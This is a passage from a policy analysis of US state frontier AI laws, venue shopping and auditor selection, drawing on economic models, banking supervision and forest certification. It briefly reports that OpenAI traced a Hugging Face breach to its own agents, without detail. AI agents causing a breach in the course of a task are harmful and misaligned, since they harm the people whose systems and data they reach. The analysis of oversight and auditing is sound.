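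### Why states may run too few experiments, or the wrong ones

In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that "a single courageous state" could serve as a laboratory for new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Lawyers have since used the idea to defend state control of matters ranging from medical marijuana to jury procedure, according to *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007). One weakness of the idea is that a state can leave the burden of experimenting to others.

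*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models this problem with two states that want somewhat different policies. Each state chooses a version of the policy and decides whether to pay for a serious trial. Both then see the results, and each either keeps its own version or adopts its neighbour's. A trial costs *k* and succeeds with probability *p*, and a success is worth 1. A state values a policy less the further it is from the state's ideal.

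In one of the paper's examples, *p* is 1/3 and *k* is 1/4. A state on its own would run the trial, because the expected gain of 0.33 exceeds the cost of 0.25. But if its neighbour is trying an identical policy, the state's own trial matters only when it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. The chance of that is 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.22, which is less than the cost, so the state would rather wait and copy.

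A state can keep its neighbour from relying on its trial by testing a version of the law that the neighbour would dislike. The neighbour then has to run its own trial, but the two states learn less from each other. Both may even choose versions more extreme than the ones they prefer, just to keep their laws different. They would be better off agreeing to test more similar versions, but each would have a reason to break the agreement.

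Callander and Harstad then add a central government that waits for the results and imposes one of the two policies on both states, preferring a successful one. A state that runs no trial may now have to adopt its neighbour's policy. In the example, this makes free-riding less attractive, so the states' policies don't need to be so far apart. The figures below assume that the states' ideals are 0.3 apart and that each state's loss is the square of its distance from its ideal.

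| Arrangement | Distance between the policies | Expected net gain for each state |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible for both states | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| States decide everything | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| States run trials, then the centre imposes one policy | 0.56 | 0.21 |

If the states' ideal policies are more than about 0.41 apart, the prospect of a central decision leads the states to choose more similar policies, because each wants its own version to appeal to the national median voter. But imposing one policy on such different states does more harm than good. In this example, central harmonisation is better only when the ideals are less than 0.35 apart.

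In the model, centralising works better after the trials than before them, and only in some conditions. With two states, harmonisation can be better only if each trial is more likely to fail than succeed. With *n* states, each trial's chance of success must be below 1/*n*, or 2% for fifty states, because with many trials at least one will probably succeed anyway. These limits don't apply if uniformity is valuable enough in itself. According to the paper, payments from states that copy a policy to the state that developed it could produce the best outcome without any central government.

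These conclusions depend on the assumptions that everyone can see whether a trial succeeded, that every version of a policy is equally likely to succeed, and that states can choose only between policies that someone has tried. In the model, the central government imposes a single policy, so there is no equivalent of a federal floor, and one state's policy doesn't directly protect people in another.

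Frontier AI laws fit the first and last of these assumptions badly. No one can observe a catastrophe that a law prevented, and people everywhere would benefit from its prevention, which gives other states even more reason to leave the work to California. The model still suggests that Congress could act too early, because a federal ceiling adopted now would select one policy before any state has results to compare.

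The model predicts that states left to themselves will often try policies that are too different from one another, but the frontier AI laws are very similar. The prospect of a federal law might explain this. Capitol News Illinois described the signing of Illinois's law as part of a push for a "state-driven national framework", and a state that hopes to shape such a framework has a reason to keep its law close to those of other states. But the laws could also be similar because copying a law takes less work than writing one.

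### From a vetoed bill to three similar laws

The threshold of 10^26 computing operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. California's SB 1047 used the same threshold and added a second condition, that training had cost over $100 million. Besides the annual audits and the kill switch, the bill would have required developers to publish a safety protocol and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.

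When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report recommended more transparency and incident reporting. SB 53 followed that approach in 2025, dropping the earlier bill's shutdown and audit requirements and its ban on releasing risky models. But it kept the computing threshold that Newsom had criticised, which suggests that the burden on developers mattered more to its passage than how it determined which developers to cover.

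New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It also barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and it set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to replace most of it with language from SB 53. They removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. New York also created an office in its financial regulator where large developers must file disclosure statements.

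Illinois legislators had several frontier AI bills before them in 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), a House bill, used the title of California's law and proposed a public computing cluster called ILCompute, after California's CalCompute. It went to a committee in February and stayed there. A rival Senate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

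The bill that succeeded, SB 315, passed the Illinois senate on 21 May, after four floor amendments, and the full legislature on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) traces many of the law's core obligations to the California and New York laws.

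| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In effect since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Takes effect in January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Computing threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Financial threshold | Over $100 million in training costs | Over $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | Over $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | Over $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties |
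| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The three enacted laws are weaker than SB 1047 and have converged on nearly the same duties, but strictness has begun to rise again with the Illinois audit. SB 1047's tripling of fines for repeat violations survived, though the amounts are smaller. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that faces the heavier duties, so publicity may deter developers more than the fine does.

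### What Illinois added

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to check whether a developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, which includes following the developer's own framework. The auditor doesn't have to test whether the model is dangerous, though law firms often describe Illinois as requiring audits of AI models. A developer could therefore pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

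The audit still gives outsiders findings from an independent review, which California's law does not. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material deviations. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

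Audits of this kind need competent auditors and a way to identify them. Two California bills from 2025 addressed this. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that state-approved private organisations certify AI systems. An early version also gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have created a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Neither bill used a computing threshold or required frontier developers to be audited. The liability defence was the riskier idea, because developers could choose the most lenient certifier and still be protected.

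Illinois also copied a weakness in California's law, its narrow definition of a reportable incident. Pritzker signed the law two weeks before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents, so Illinois legislators could not have learned from that case. States had similarly copied typographical errors in the fair trade laws, although California's definition had looked reasonable.

### Colorado, Utah and Connecticut

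Colorado passed a different kind of AI law in 2024. It targeted discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as those about hiring and lending, and had no computing threshold. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the businesses also had to assess the systems' effects. The state attorney general could seek up to $20,000 per violation under consumer protection law.

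Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the law even when he signed it, and in 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, while the suits from xAI and the Justice Department were still undecided, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

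The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but businesses had been lobbying against the law for two years and the governor already wanted to amend it. Other states can learn from Colorado that such a law is hard to defend politically, but not whether the original duties would have reduced discrimination or what they would have cost, because those duties never took effect.

Utah's HB 286 was much closer to California's law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and required a public safety plan and incident reports within 15 days. It also required a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach, and gave whistleblowers a right to sue.

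HB 286 cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which later died in the senate. The letter probably hurt the bill's chances, especially in a state run by the president's party. But most state AI bills fail even without White House opposition, so it is hard to know whether this one would have passed without the letter.

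Republican voters did not punish Fiefia for the bill. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he has since won the seat. Voters may have had many other reasons to choose him, but his win is at least one counterexample for colleagues who feared that opposing the White House on AI would end their careers. He also co-chairs a bipartisan group of state legislators working on AI policy, which can help bills spread between states regardless of party.

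Connecticut moved in the opposite direction from Colorado in the same month. Its senate had passed broad AI bills in 2024 and 2025, but neither got through the House, and Governor Ned Lamont had resisted that approach. Legislators tried again in 2026 with SB 5. CCIA opposed the bill at a hearing in March and unsuccessfully requested a veto, warning that the bill "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast. SB 5 shows that a state can act despite organised industry opposition and earlier failures, although it is not one of the three frontier incident-reporting laws.

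### Patchwork or common standard

About one in nine of the state AI bills that CCIA counted in 2025 became law, 131 in total. California's SB 53 is the only one of the three frontier laws that could be among them, because CCIA published its count in November, before Hochul signed New York's.

Figures like these depend heavily on what counts as an AI law. Migineishvili and colleagues, in *Regulating AI: Where U.S. State Policy and HCI (Mis)align*, cite a count that rose from one law in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. CCIA's figure covers a different period, so the similarity is a coincidence.

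Lawyers disagree about whether the frontier laws add to a patchwork. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says that Illinois adds to "an emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) also finds them very similar, apart from the audit requirement.

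None of the main duties in the table requires a developer to break another state's law. A report made within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, an Illinois audit breaks no rule in New York, and a developer could write one safety framework to satisfy all three states. For frontier developers, then, the "patchwork" of state laws means some repeated paperwork more than incompatible demands. The term fits better for companies that use AI in hiring, lending or health care, where state laws differ much more.

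The repetition could still grow, because a developer must report to different offices and each state's officials may interpret the same words differently. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own only if the federal rule meets several conditions, including an equivalent audit. The clause does not cover compliance with California's or New York's law. States could remove some of the duplication by accepting each other's reports, without waiting for Congress.

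New York's law fits well with California's largely because Hochul insisted on replacing a stricter bill with California's language. If she had signed the original bill, developers would have faced more varied but stronger rules.

### Whether the states are laboratories

The frontier laws have so far produced very few results for other states to learn from. By the end of November 2026, California's had been in effect for eleven months, and the other two had not taken effect. No state appears to have evaluated its own law. California's emergency office has to begin publishing annual summaries of incident reports in 2027, and Illinois has until January 2029 to produce its first. Both states' summaries will count the incidents that developers report, so they will be little help in estimating how many dangerous incidents the laws prevented.

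Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, criticise the "mythology of state laboratories" more generally. They argue that states have weak incentives to experiment, and they distinguish experiments by the rigour of their design, such as whether they control for other causes. Frontier AI laws would be hard to test even in a carefully designed experiment. Researchers can compare smoking in a city with a ban to smoking in a city without one. But a developer usually sells the same model in Illinois and Indiana, so if Illinois's audit makes the model safer, Indiana gets the same improvement and can't serve as a comparison.

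Researchers could compare developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, or the same developer before and after a legal duty takes effect. But few companies train frontier models, and much else in the field changes from year to year. More modest evidence may be the most useful, such as whether an auditor finds that a company ignored its own framework, or whether officials in two states interpret the same report differently.

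States have also studied AI in advance. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 31 had set up AI committees and 18 of those had published reports. The reports emphasised benefits more than risks, which they often discussed only superficially. A committee can help legislators understand the technology, but it can't tell them how well a law works before anyone has applied it.

So far, legislators have mostly learned from each other which bills a governor will sign, as SB 53 and the final RAISE Act both reflect. The Hugging Face breach exposed gaps in what the laws cover, and California's governor responded by proposing stronger rules. If New York and Illinois now widen their definitions of an incident, that would be better evidence of learning than their original decision to copy California's.

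## Choosing the friendliest venue and what it does to the strictness of rules

Supporters of AI safety rules went to the state legislatures after Congress failed to act, and industry associations then asked Congress to override the states. Political scientists call it venue shopping when people take an issue to the body most likely to give them the result they want. Companies can also shop for a lenient supervisor, auditor or jurisdiction. Many people fear that this weakens every rule to the level of the most lenient venue. Researchers have measured the effect on rules in banking, international lending and forestry, with mixed results.

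### Why the losing side moves

E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that the losing side in a dispute has a reason to move it, because bringing in outsiders might change the result. The winning side wants to keep the dispute small for the same reason.

Suppose that winning is worth $20 million to each side, and that one group has a 10% chance of winning in the current venue and a 30% chance in another. Moving is worth $4 million to that group, so it will move if doing so costs less than that. Its opponent already has a 90% chance, so it could gain at most $2 million by moving, even to a venue where it was certain to win. The option to move therefore mostly helps the losing side. The winning side also has to pay to defend its position in a second venue.

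Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones applied this idea to American nuclear power in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). In the 1950s one joint committee of Congress and one federal commission controlled nuclear policy, and both promoted the industry. Opponents took their objections to courts, licensing hearings, state regulators and other congressional committees. Bad publicity drew in more venues, whose hearings produced more of it. By 1977 Congress had abolished the commission and the joint committee, and after 1978 no American utility ordered a new reactor for about thirty years. Rising costs and weak demand for electricity also contributed to the halt in orders.

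Moving to another venue takes money and skill. A lawsuit needs lawyers and a plaintiff with a right to sue, while a campaign in a state capital needs lobbyists who know the legislators. Sarah Pralle studied environmental groups in British Columbia that got little from the provincial government and turned to foreign buyers of the province's timber. In a 2003 article, she argued that groups choose venues partly by their odds of winning and partly by what suits their staff, habits and idea of themselves, and that they learn by trial and error. A large company can afford to be active in many venues at once, which partly offsets the advantage that moving gives to groups that lost in an earlier venue.

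Pralle's later work on lawn pesticides shows both sides seeking the venues that favoured them. The Quebec town of Hudson restricted the chemicals in 1991, and many other Canadian towns did the same after Canada's Supreme Court upheld Hudson's by-law in 2001. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that federal law left towns free to regulate pesticides. The industry then turned to the state legislatures, most of which barred local rules.

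Advocates of strict rules have an advantage in a country where many venues can add rules and few can cancel them. A safety group that loses in Congress can still win something in New York, because New York can act alone. A company that loses in New York needs a body that can overrule the state, since a victory in Texas would leave New York's rule in place. This is why opponents of state AI laws turned to Congress, the president and the courts.

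### How friendly a certifier can be

A company that shops for a favourable opinion has another problem: the opinion is useful only if other people believe it. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, analyse this for the "sponsor" of a product or idea, such as a firm that wants others to adopt its technical standard. The model has three steps:

1. The sponsor chooses a certifier. Certifiers differ in how much weight they give to the sponsor's interests and how much to the users'.
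2. The certifier examines the product and decides whether to endorse it. It may also demand changes to the price or design.
3. Users, who know how friendly the certifier is, decide whether to adopt the product.

A tough certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but users trust its endorsement more. The sponsor therefore wants the friendliest certifier that users will still trust.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let a product's value to users be *a* + *q*, where *a* is the part everyone can see and *q* is hidden quality, equally likely to lie anywhere from −10 to 10. The certifier measures *q* and endorses the product if *q* is at least *t*. The average hidden quality of endorsed products is then (*t* + 10)/2, so users adopt an endorsed product if

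*a* + (*t* + 10)/2 ≥ 0.

The sponsor looks for the lowest *t* that satisfies this condition, which is *t* = −2*a* − 10. A certifier that cared only about users would endorse a product only when *a* + *q* is at least zero.

| Visible appeal (*a*) | Lowest standard that users will believe (*t*) | Chance of endorsement | Chance with a certifier that cares only about users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10, so the product needs no certifier | 100% | 50% |
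| −2 | −6 | 80% | 40% |
| −5 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| −8 | 6 | 20% | 10% |

A sponsor can use a friendly certifier only if its product is strong; otherwise it has to accept a strict one. In this version, half of the products that the friendly certifier endorses leave their users worse off. Users adopt endorsed products anyway because they can't tell the good ones from the bad and they break even on average.

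The sponsor can also improve the product. Suppose the sponsor earns 10 if users adopt the product as it is, or 7.5 if they adopt it after a change worth 2 to them. With *a* at −5, the change raises the chance of endorsement from 50% to 70% and expected earnings from 5 to 5.25. With *a* at −2, the change makes adoption certain but lowers expected earnings from 8 to 7.5. In line with a general result in their model, Lerner and Tirole expect more attractive products to go with friendlier certification and fewer concessions to users.

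In 2007, Lerner, Tirole and Benjamin Chiao tested the theory using the rules of about sixty standards bodies. Bodies friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them, as the model predicts. This finding is a correlation, and it comes from technical standards bodies that did not deal mainly with safety.

### What this predicts for AI auditors

The model predicts that a developer with a good reputation will choose a friendly auditor and that a developer in trouble will need a stricter one. OpenAI's behaviour after the Hugging Face breach fits this fairly well. It brought in METR and Redwood Research, whose opinion matters to people worried about AI risk. But it also limited what they could examine, as a sponsor would if it wanted to concede no more than necessary.

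The discipline in the model may fail for catastrophic risk, though. A business that buys access to an AI model cares whether the AI works and whether it leaks data. But the business would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it has little reason to insist on an auditor who looks for catastrophic risks. If customers would buy access anyway, the developer can choose the friendliest auditor or none at all.

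The basic model includes only sponsors and users, so its advice on regulation doesn't apply to a product that endangers bystanders. Lerner and Tirole conclude that regulation can't improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation does harm when the standard is attractive.

When the law requires an audit, the developer no longer has to convince anyone and needs only a legally qualified auditor. Even under Illinois's rules on auditors' independence, an auditor who hopes to do next year's audit has a reason to please the developer. A government could assign auditors itself or license only demanding ones, as the FRONTIER Act's licensing system might. Lerner and Tirole find that sponsors have to concede more to users when the range of certifiers is limited, so strict licensing might produce safer models as well as more honest reports.

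A developer might also hide a failed audit and try another auditor. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, study sellers who move down a ranking of certifiers after a rejection. Certifiers often keep rejections secret, partly because sellers want to avoid the stigma. Legislators could require AI developers to disclose every auditor they engaged, including any they dismissed before the report was finished.

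Standards bodies raise a similar worry. The most trusted developer could take its preferred safety test to an industry-dominated body, and buyers might accept the result because of the developer's reputation. A lesser-known rival would have to go to a more demanding body. Most of the industry could then end up using the test that received the least scrutiny.

### Banks with two supervisors

The effect of having several supervisors depends on who decides which one applies. Suppose three auditors would demand safety levels of 2, 5 and 8. A developer that can choose its auditor needs to meet only level 2, one that is assigned an auditor at random must meet level 5 on average, and one that must satisfy all three has to meet level 8.

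American banking offers evidence on this. State-chartered banks answer to both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Under a 1994 law, the two began taking turns to examine many of these banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used the rotation as a natural experiment. Because the schedule determined which supervisor came next, differences between state and federal ratings of the same bank should reflect the supervisors and not the bank's choice.

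The study covers examinations from 1996 to 2010. Examiners rate a bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble), and the rotation included only banks whose last rating was 1 or 2.

| Rating decision | Federal share | State share |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Both supervisors applied the same rules. Their ratings differed most on a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. When it was the federal supervisor's turn, banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans, though these changes were small. Their lending grew no more slowly, which is some evidence against the idea that federal supervisors were simply too harsh.

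Leniency seems to have done harm. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was associated with a 40% higher likelihood of severe distress later. The rotation doesn't prove that leniency caused the distress, because nothing assigned lenient supervisors to some states and strict ones to others. In the published article, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) wrote that inconsistency "may adversely impact" regulation; the 2013 version omitted "may".

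The study also compared the rotation with the earlier arrangement, in which both supervisors examined a bank in the same period. After the change, state-chartered banks got better ratings than similar banks outside the scheme and held slightly less equity. So supervision probably loosened when banks began facing one supervisor at a time. This interpretation depends on the stricter supervisor having prevailed in the earlier period, which the researchers think plausible.

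State supervisors were more lenient mainly where local unemployment was high, but also where they had less money and fewer trained staff. The researchers found no support for the theory that supervisors were lenient with banks in the hope of working for them later.

This matters for the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, because states can enforce the same wording differently. California has the strongest economic reason to be lenient, since several of the largest developers have their headquarters there. The parallel with banking is loose, however, because a state official may worry that closing a local bank will cut off credit to a whole town, while an incident report from OpenAI poses no such threat.

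Banks in the rotation could not choose their next examiner, but a bank can change its supervisor by changing its charter. Agarwal and colleagues cite the mortgage lender Countrywide, which moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 after other regulators began to scrutinise its property appraisals and riskier loans. The same office supervised Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. Congress voted in 2010 to abolish the office.

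### Lenders that compete for borrowers

The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund lend to governments on condition that they change their policies. A government that can borrow elsewhere has less reason to accept these conditions. Hernandez (2017), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, examined 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that the World Bank attached 15% fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. With a one-point increase, a loan that would have had 20 conditions would have about 17.

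According to Maroof (2020), in *Assessing the Impact of China's Aid on the World Bank Conditionality*, Hernandez thought the World Bank might ask for more reforms, rather than fewer, if the extra money left countries with too much debt. In an earlier version of the study, Hernandez (2015) reported that aid from the established, mostly Western donors rarely changed the conditions, and that when it did, the World Bank asked for more. Whether another lender weakened the terms therefore depended on who the lender was, plausibly because Western donors want much the same reforms as the World Bank.

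Other research casts doubt on the size of the Chinese effect. Richard Clark and Lindsay Dolan found that Chinese aid did not affect how strict the World Bank's conditions were. Counting conditions is also a crude way to measure strictness, because one hard condition can matter more than five easy ones.

Iaydjiev (2018), in *The Fund as junior partner*, reports that after the financial crisis the resources of regional emergency lenders grew from about $18 billion in 2008 to over $873 billion in 2013, or from 5% to 114% of the IMF's own resources. Clark's 2022 article on the IMF, which he summarises in *Can International Organizations Constrain States?* on The Journal of Politics Blog, found that countries belonging to rival lenders negotiated less demanding programmes with the IMF. A government can benefit just by threatening to borrow from a rival.

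Clark also found that lenders can protect their loan conditions by working together. When the IMF and the European Union lent jointly to Ireland and Greece, neither country could play the two lenders off against each other. Lenders cooperated most easily when their most powerful members were political allies. The IMF has rarely worked with a Russian-led fund that attaches few conditions to its loans.

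Weaker conditions are not always worse. Many economists have criticised the IMF for demanding too much austerity, and a borrower with another option may avoid a bad policy as well as a good one. The lending studies show that competition changes the terms, but not that the stricter terms were better.

### Forest labels, where standards partly rose

Competition between forest certification schemes had a different result. Environmental groups, timber users and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993 to certify well-managed forests. The American paper and timber industry soon launched its own scheme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which at first relied on companies' self-reporting. Landowners could choose either scheme, so a race to the bottom seemed likely.

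Instead, the industry scheme became stricter, introducing outside audits and eventually separating from the trade association that created it. Christine Overdevest, who compared the schemes in 2010, attributed much of this to public comparison. Environmental groups published the differences and pressed large retailers to prefer FSC wood, as Home Depot agreed to do in 1999. The industry's label was worth little to landowners if big buyers refused it.

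The rise was only partial. In a 2020 study, Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore found that the American versions of the two schemes had not converged, and that the FSC still had more of the specific, costly requirements. The FSC has also added a requirement since 2014 that certified companies leave at least 80% of large untouched forest areas in their natural state. However, strict written standards are weaker evidence than healthier forests, and landowners who already manage their forests well may be the most likely to apply for a label.

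### When shopping weakens rules

The forest case differs from the lending cases mainly in that a third party could reject the outcome. A landowner chose the label, but a retailer with a reputation to protect decided whether to accept it. When a government borrows from a lenient fund, the money is worth the same as money from a stricter one, and no third party can reject it. This fits the Lerner and Tirole model, in which a lenient venue is attractive only to the extent that the people whose acceptance matters don't mind its leniency.

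| Case | Who chose the venue | Who could reject a lenient result | Change in strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examinations | A fixed calendar | The federal supervisor, at its next turn | Looser than when both examined together |
| IMF and World Bank loans | The borrowing government | Nobody, once the rival lender agreed | Looser for the IMF, disputed for the World Bank |
| Forest labels | The landowner | Large retailers | Partly stricter |

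Developers have little room to choose the most lenient state frontier AI law. A developer that offers its models in California, New York and Illinois has to obey all three states' laws, and offering them in a more lenient fourth state does not exempt it from the other three. Developers have more room to choose leniency if they pick their own auditors, or if several agencies can grant federal licences.

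When venues accept each other's decisions, developers can gain a new way to shop for the most lenient one. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala proposes that countries recognise each other's safety certificates when these meet strong common standards, which would save developers from repeating tests. But if one recognised body is careless, developers have a reason to go to it, because its certificate gives them access to every participating market. Mutual recognition is much safer for incident reports, which only pass on information, than for audits or approvals, which require judgement.

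### Choosing the policy area as well as the venue

An advocate can sometimes stay in the same legislature but change what a bill appears to be about. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, call this subsystem shopping. A policy subsystem is the set of committees, agencies, interest groups and experts that deal with one field, such as policing or insurance. AI affects many fields, so sponsors can attach an AI bill to the field where they expect the least resistance.

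The study combines a survey with four case studies of state AI laws enacted between 2019 and 2022. In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2%.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
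| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits when police use AI | 51% | 18% |

Of the respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But only about 43 Democrats took part, so the survey could reliably detect only a gap of roughly 17 percentage points or more between the parties. It is good evidence that they disagree over police use and formal regulation, but weaker evidence that they agree on the rest. Nobody from California replied, and the legislators who answered an email about AI may differ from those who ignored it.

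The cases show how a change of subject can win votes:

- *Idaho, 2019*. A bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial began as a measure against bias. Opponents disputed that the bias existed, so the sponsor dropped the requirement that the software be free of it and emphasised transparency. The bill passed unanimously.
- *Illinois, 2019 and 2021*. A law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews passed with support from both parties. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race.
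- *Colorado, 2021*. A bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms set ten insurance associations against twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups. It passed on a party-line vote.
- *Colorado, 2022*. A bill that paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and only two industry witnesses opposed it.

Idaho's bill passed because it was weakened, and the researchers describe light rules such as notice and consent requirements as a lowest common denominator. But Colorado's facial recognition law was fairly strict. It covered both schools and policing, which moved it away from the usual partisan dispute over crime, and police organisations were themselves divided. A friendlier venue can therefore sometimes allow a strict rule to pass without being weakened.

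Businesses sometimes supported more regulation. A trade group for bail insurers helped draft Idaho's law because software that recommended releasing more defendants threatened its members' income. AI safety campaigners could look for similar allies among industries that AI disrupts, though those industries may care more about limiting competition than preventing catastrophe.

Jacobson and colleagues think the early openings for cooperation narrowed for three reasons. AI became linked to subjects the parties already disagreed on, such as racial discrimination. Developers' lobbying, scattered at first, became better organised. Legislators also moved from requiring notices to more demanding rules, which exposed disagreements that the milder laws had hidden. The explanation is plausible, but the survey and cases end in 2022, and only Illinois allows a comparison of the same issue over time. The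 study also covers only bills that passed, so it can't show how often partisanship stopped a bill.

None of the four laws concerned catastrophic risk, which has so far avoided some of this division. Republicans and Democrats jointly sponsored both the FRONTIER Act and the rival shutdown bill in Congress, and a Utah House committee approved a Republican's frontier bill without dissent. SB 53's supporters also presented it as a transparency law, and the study found transparency to be one of the subjects on which the parties were most willing to agree. Agreement will be harder to reach on outside audits and shutdown powers, because formal regulation divided the legislators in the survey.

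### Threats to leave and actual moves

Companies often warn that strict rules will drive them elsewhere. Marwala makes the same argument about AI developers but gives no example of one that moved. Some companies have threatened to leave, delayed products or moved, but few of the well-known cases concern safety rules.

| Company and year | Rule at issue | What the company did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
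| Uber, 2016 | California's permits for testing self-driving cars | Moved its test cars to Arizona | It obtained a California permit in 2017 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | The draft EU AI Act | Its chief executive said it might leave the EU if it could not comply | Within days he said it had no plans to leave |
| Google, 2023 | EU data protection law | Launched its chatbot Bard in many other countries first | The EU launch came about two months later |
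| OpenAI, 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state | Newsom vetoed the bill |
| Meta, 2024 | EU data protection law | Withheld AI models that can process images | Its licence for those models excluded people and companies based in the EU |
| Apple, 2024 | EU competition law | Delayed a set of AI features | It released them in the EU in 2025 |

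Neither warning about frontier AI laws led to a move, though the veto of SB 1047 left one of them untested. Companies did delay and withhold products, but over privacy and competition rules. Those cases show that a developer will keep a product out of a large market when the legal risk seems high enough. A company may also blame regulation for a delay that has other causes, and outsiders can rarely check.

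Uber is the clearest example of a company moving AI activity to escape a safety rule. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber self-driving cars because the company had refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber sent the cars to Arizona, whose governor publicly welcomed them. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, but listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. The crash might have happened under California's rules too.

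California's rule applied to cars on the state's roads, so Uber could escape it by moving its cars elsewhere. Companies cannot escape the state frontier laws by moving their headquarters. Senator Wiener made the same point in reply to OpenAI's warning about SB 1047, which covered any company doing business in California.

A developer would have to give up customers to escape such a law. If a company earned $500 million a year in the United States, spread across states in proportion to population, leaving California would cost it about $60 million a year and leaving Illinois about $18 million. Writing a safety framework, reporting incidents and even paying for an annual audit should cost much less than either. A threat to leave becomes more believable as the rule gets stricter or the state gets smaller. An approval process that could delay a new model by six months might well persuade a developer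 to launch it in other states first.

Rules on training and internal testing would be easier to avoid if they applied only where the computers are, because a developer can rent computing power in another state or country. A legislature could instead apply the rules to any developer that sells in its state, wherever the training takes place. The developer would then have to leave that market to escape the rules, although officials would find it harder to inspect a data centre outside the state.

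## The European Union as a single rule-maker

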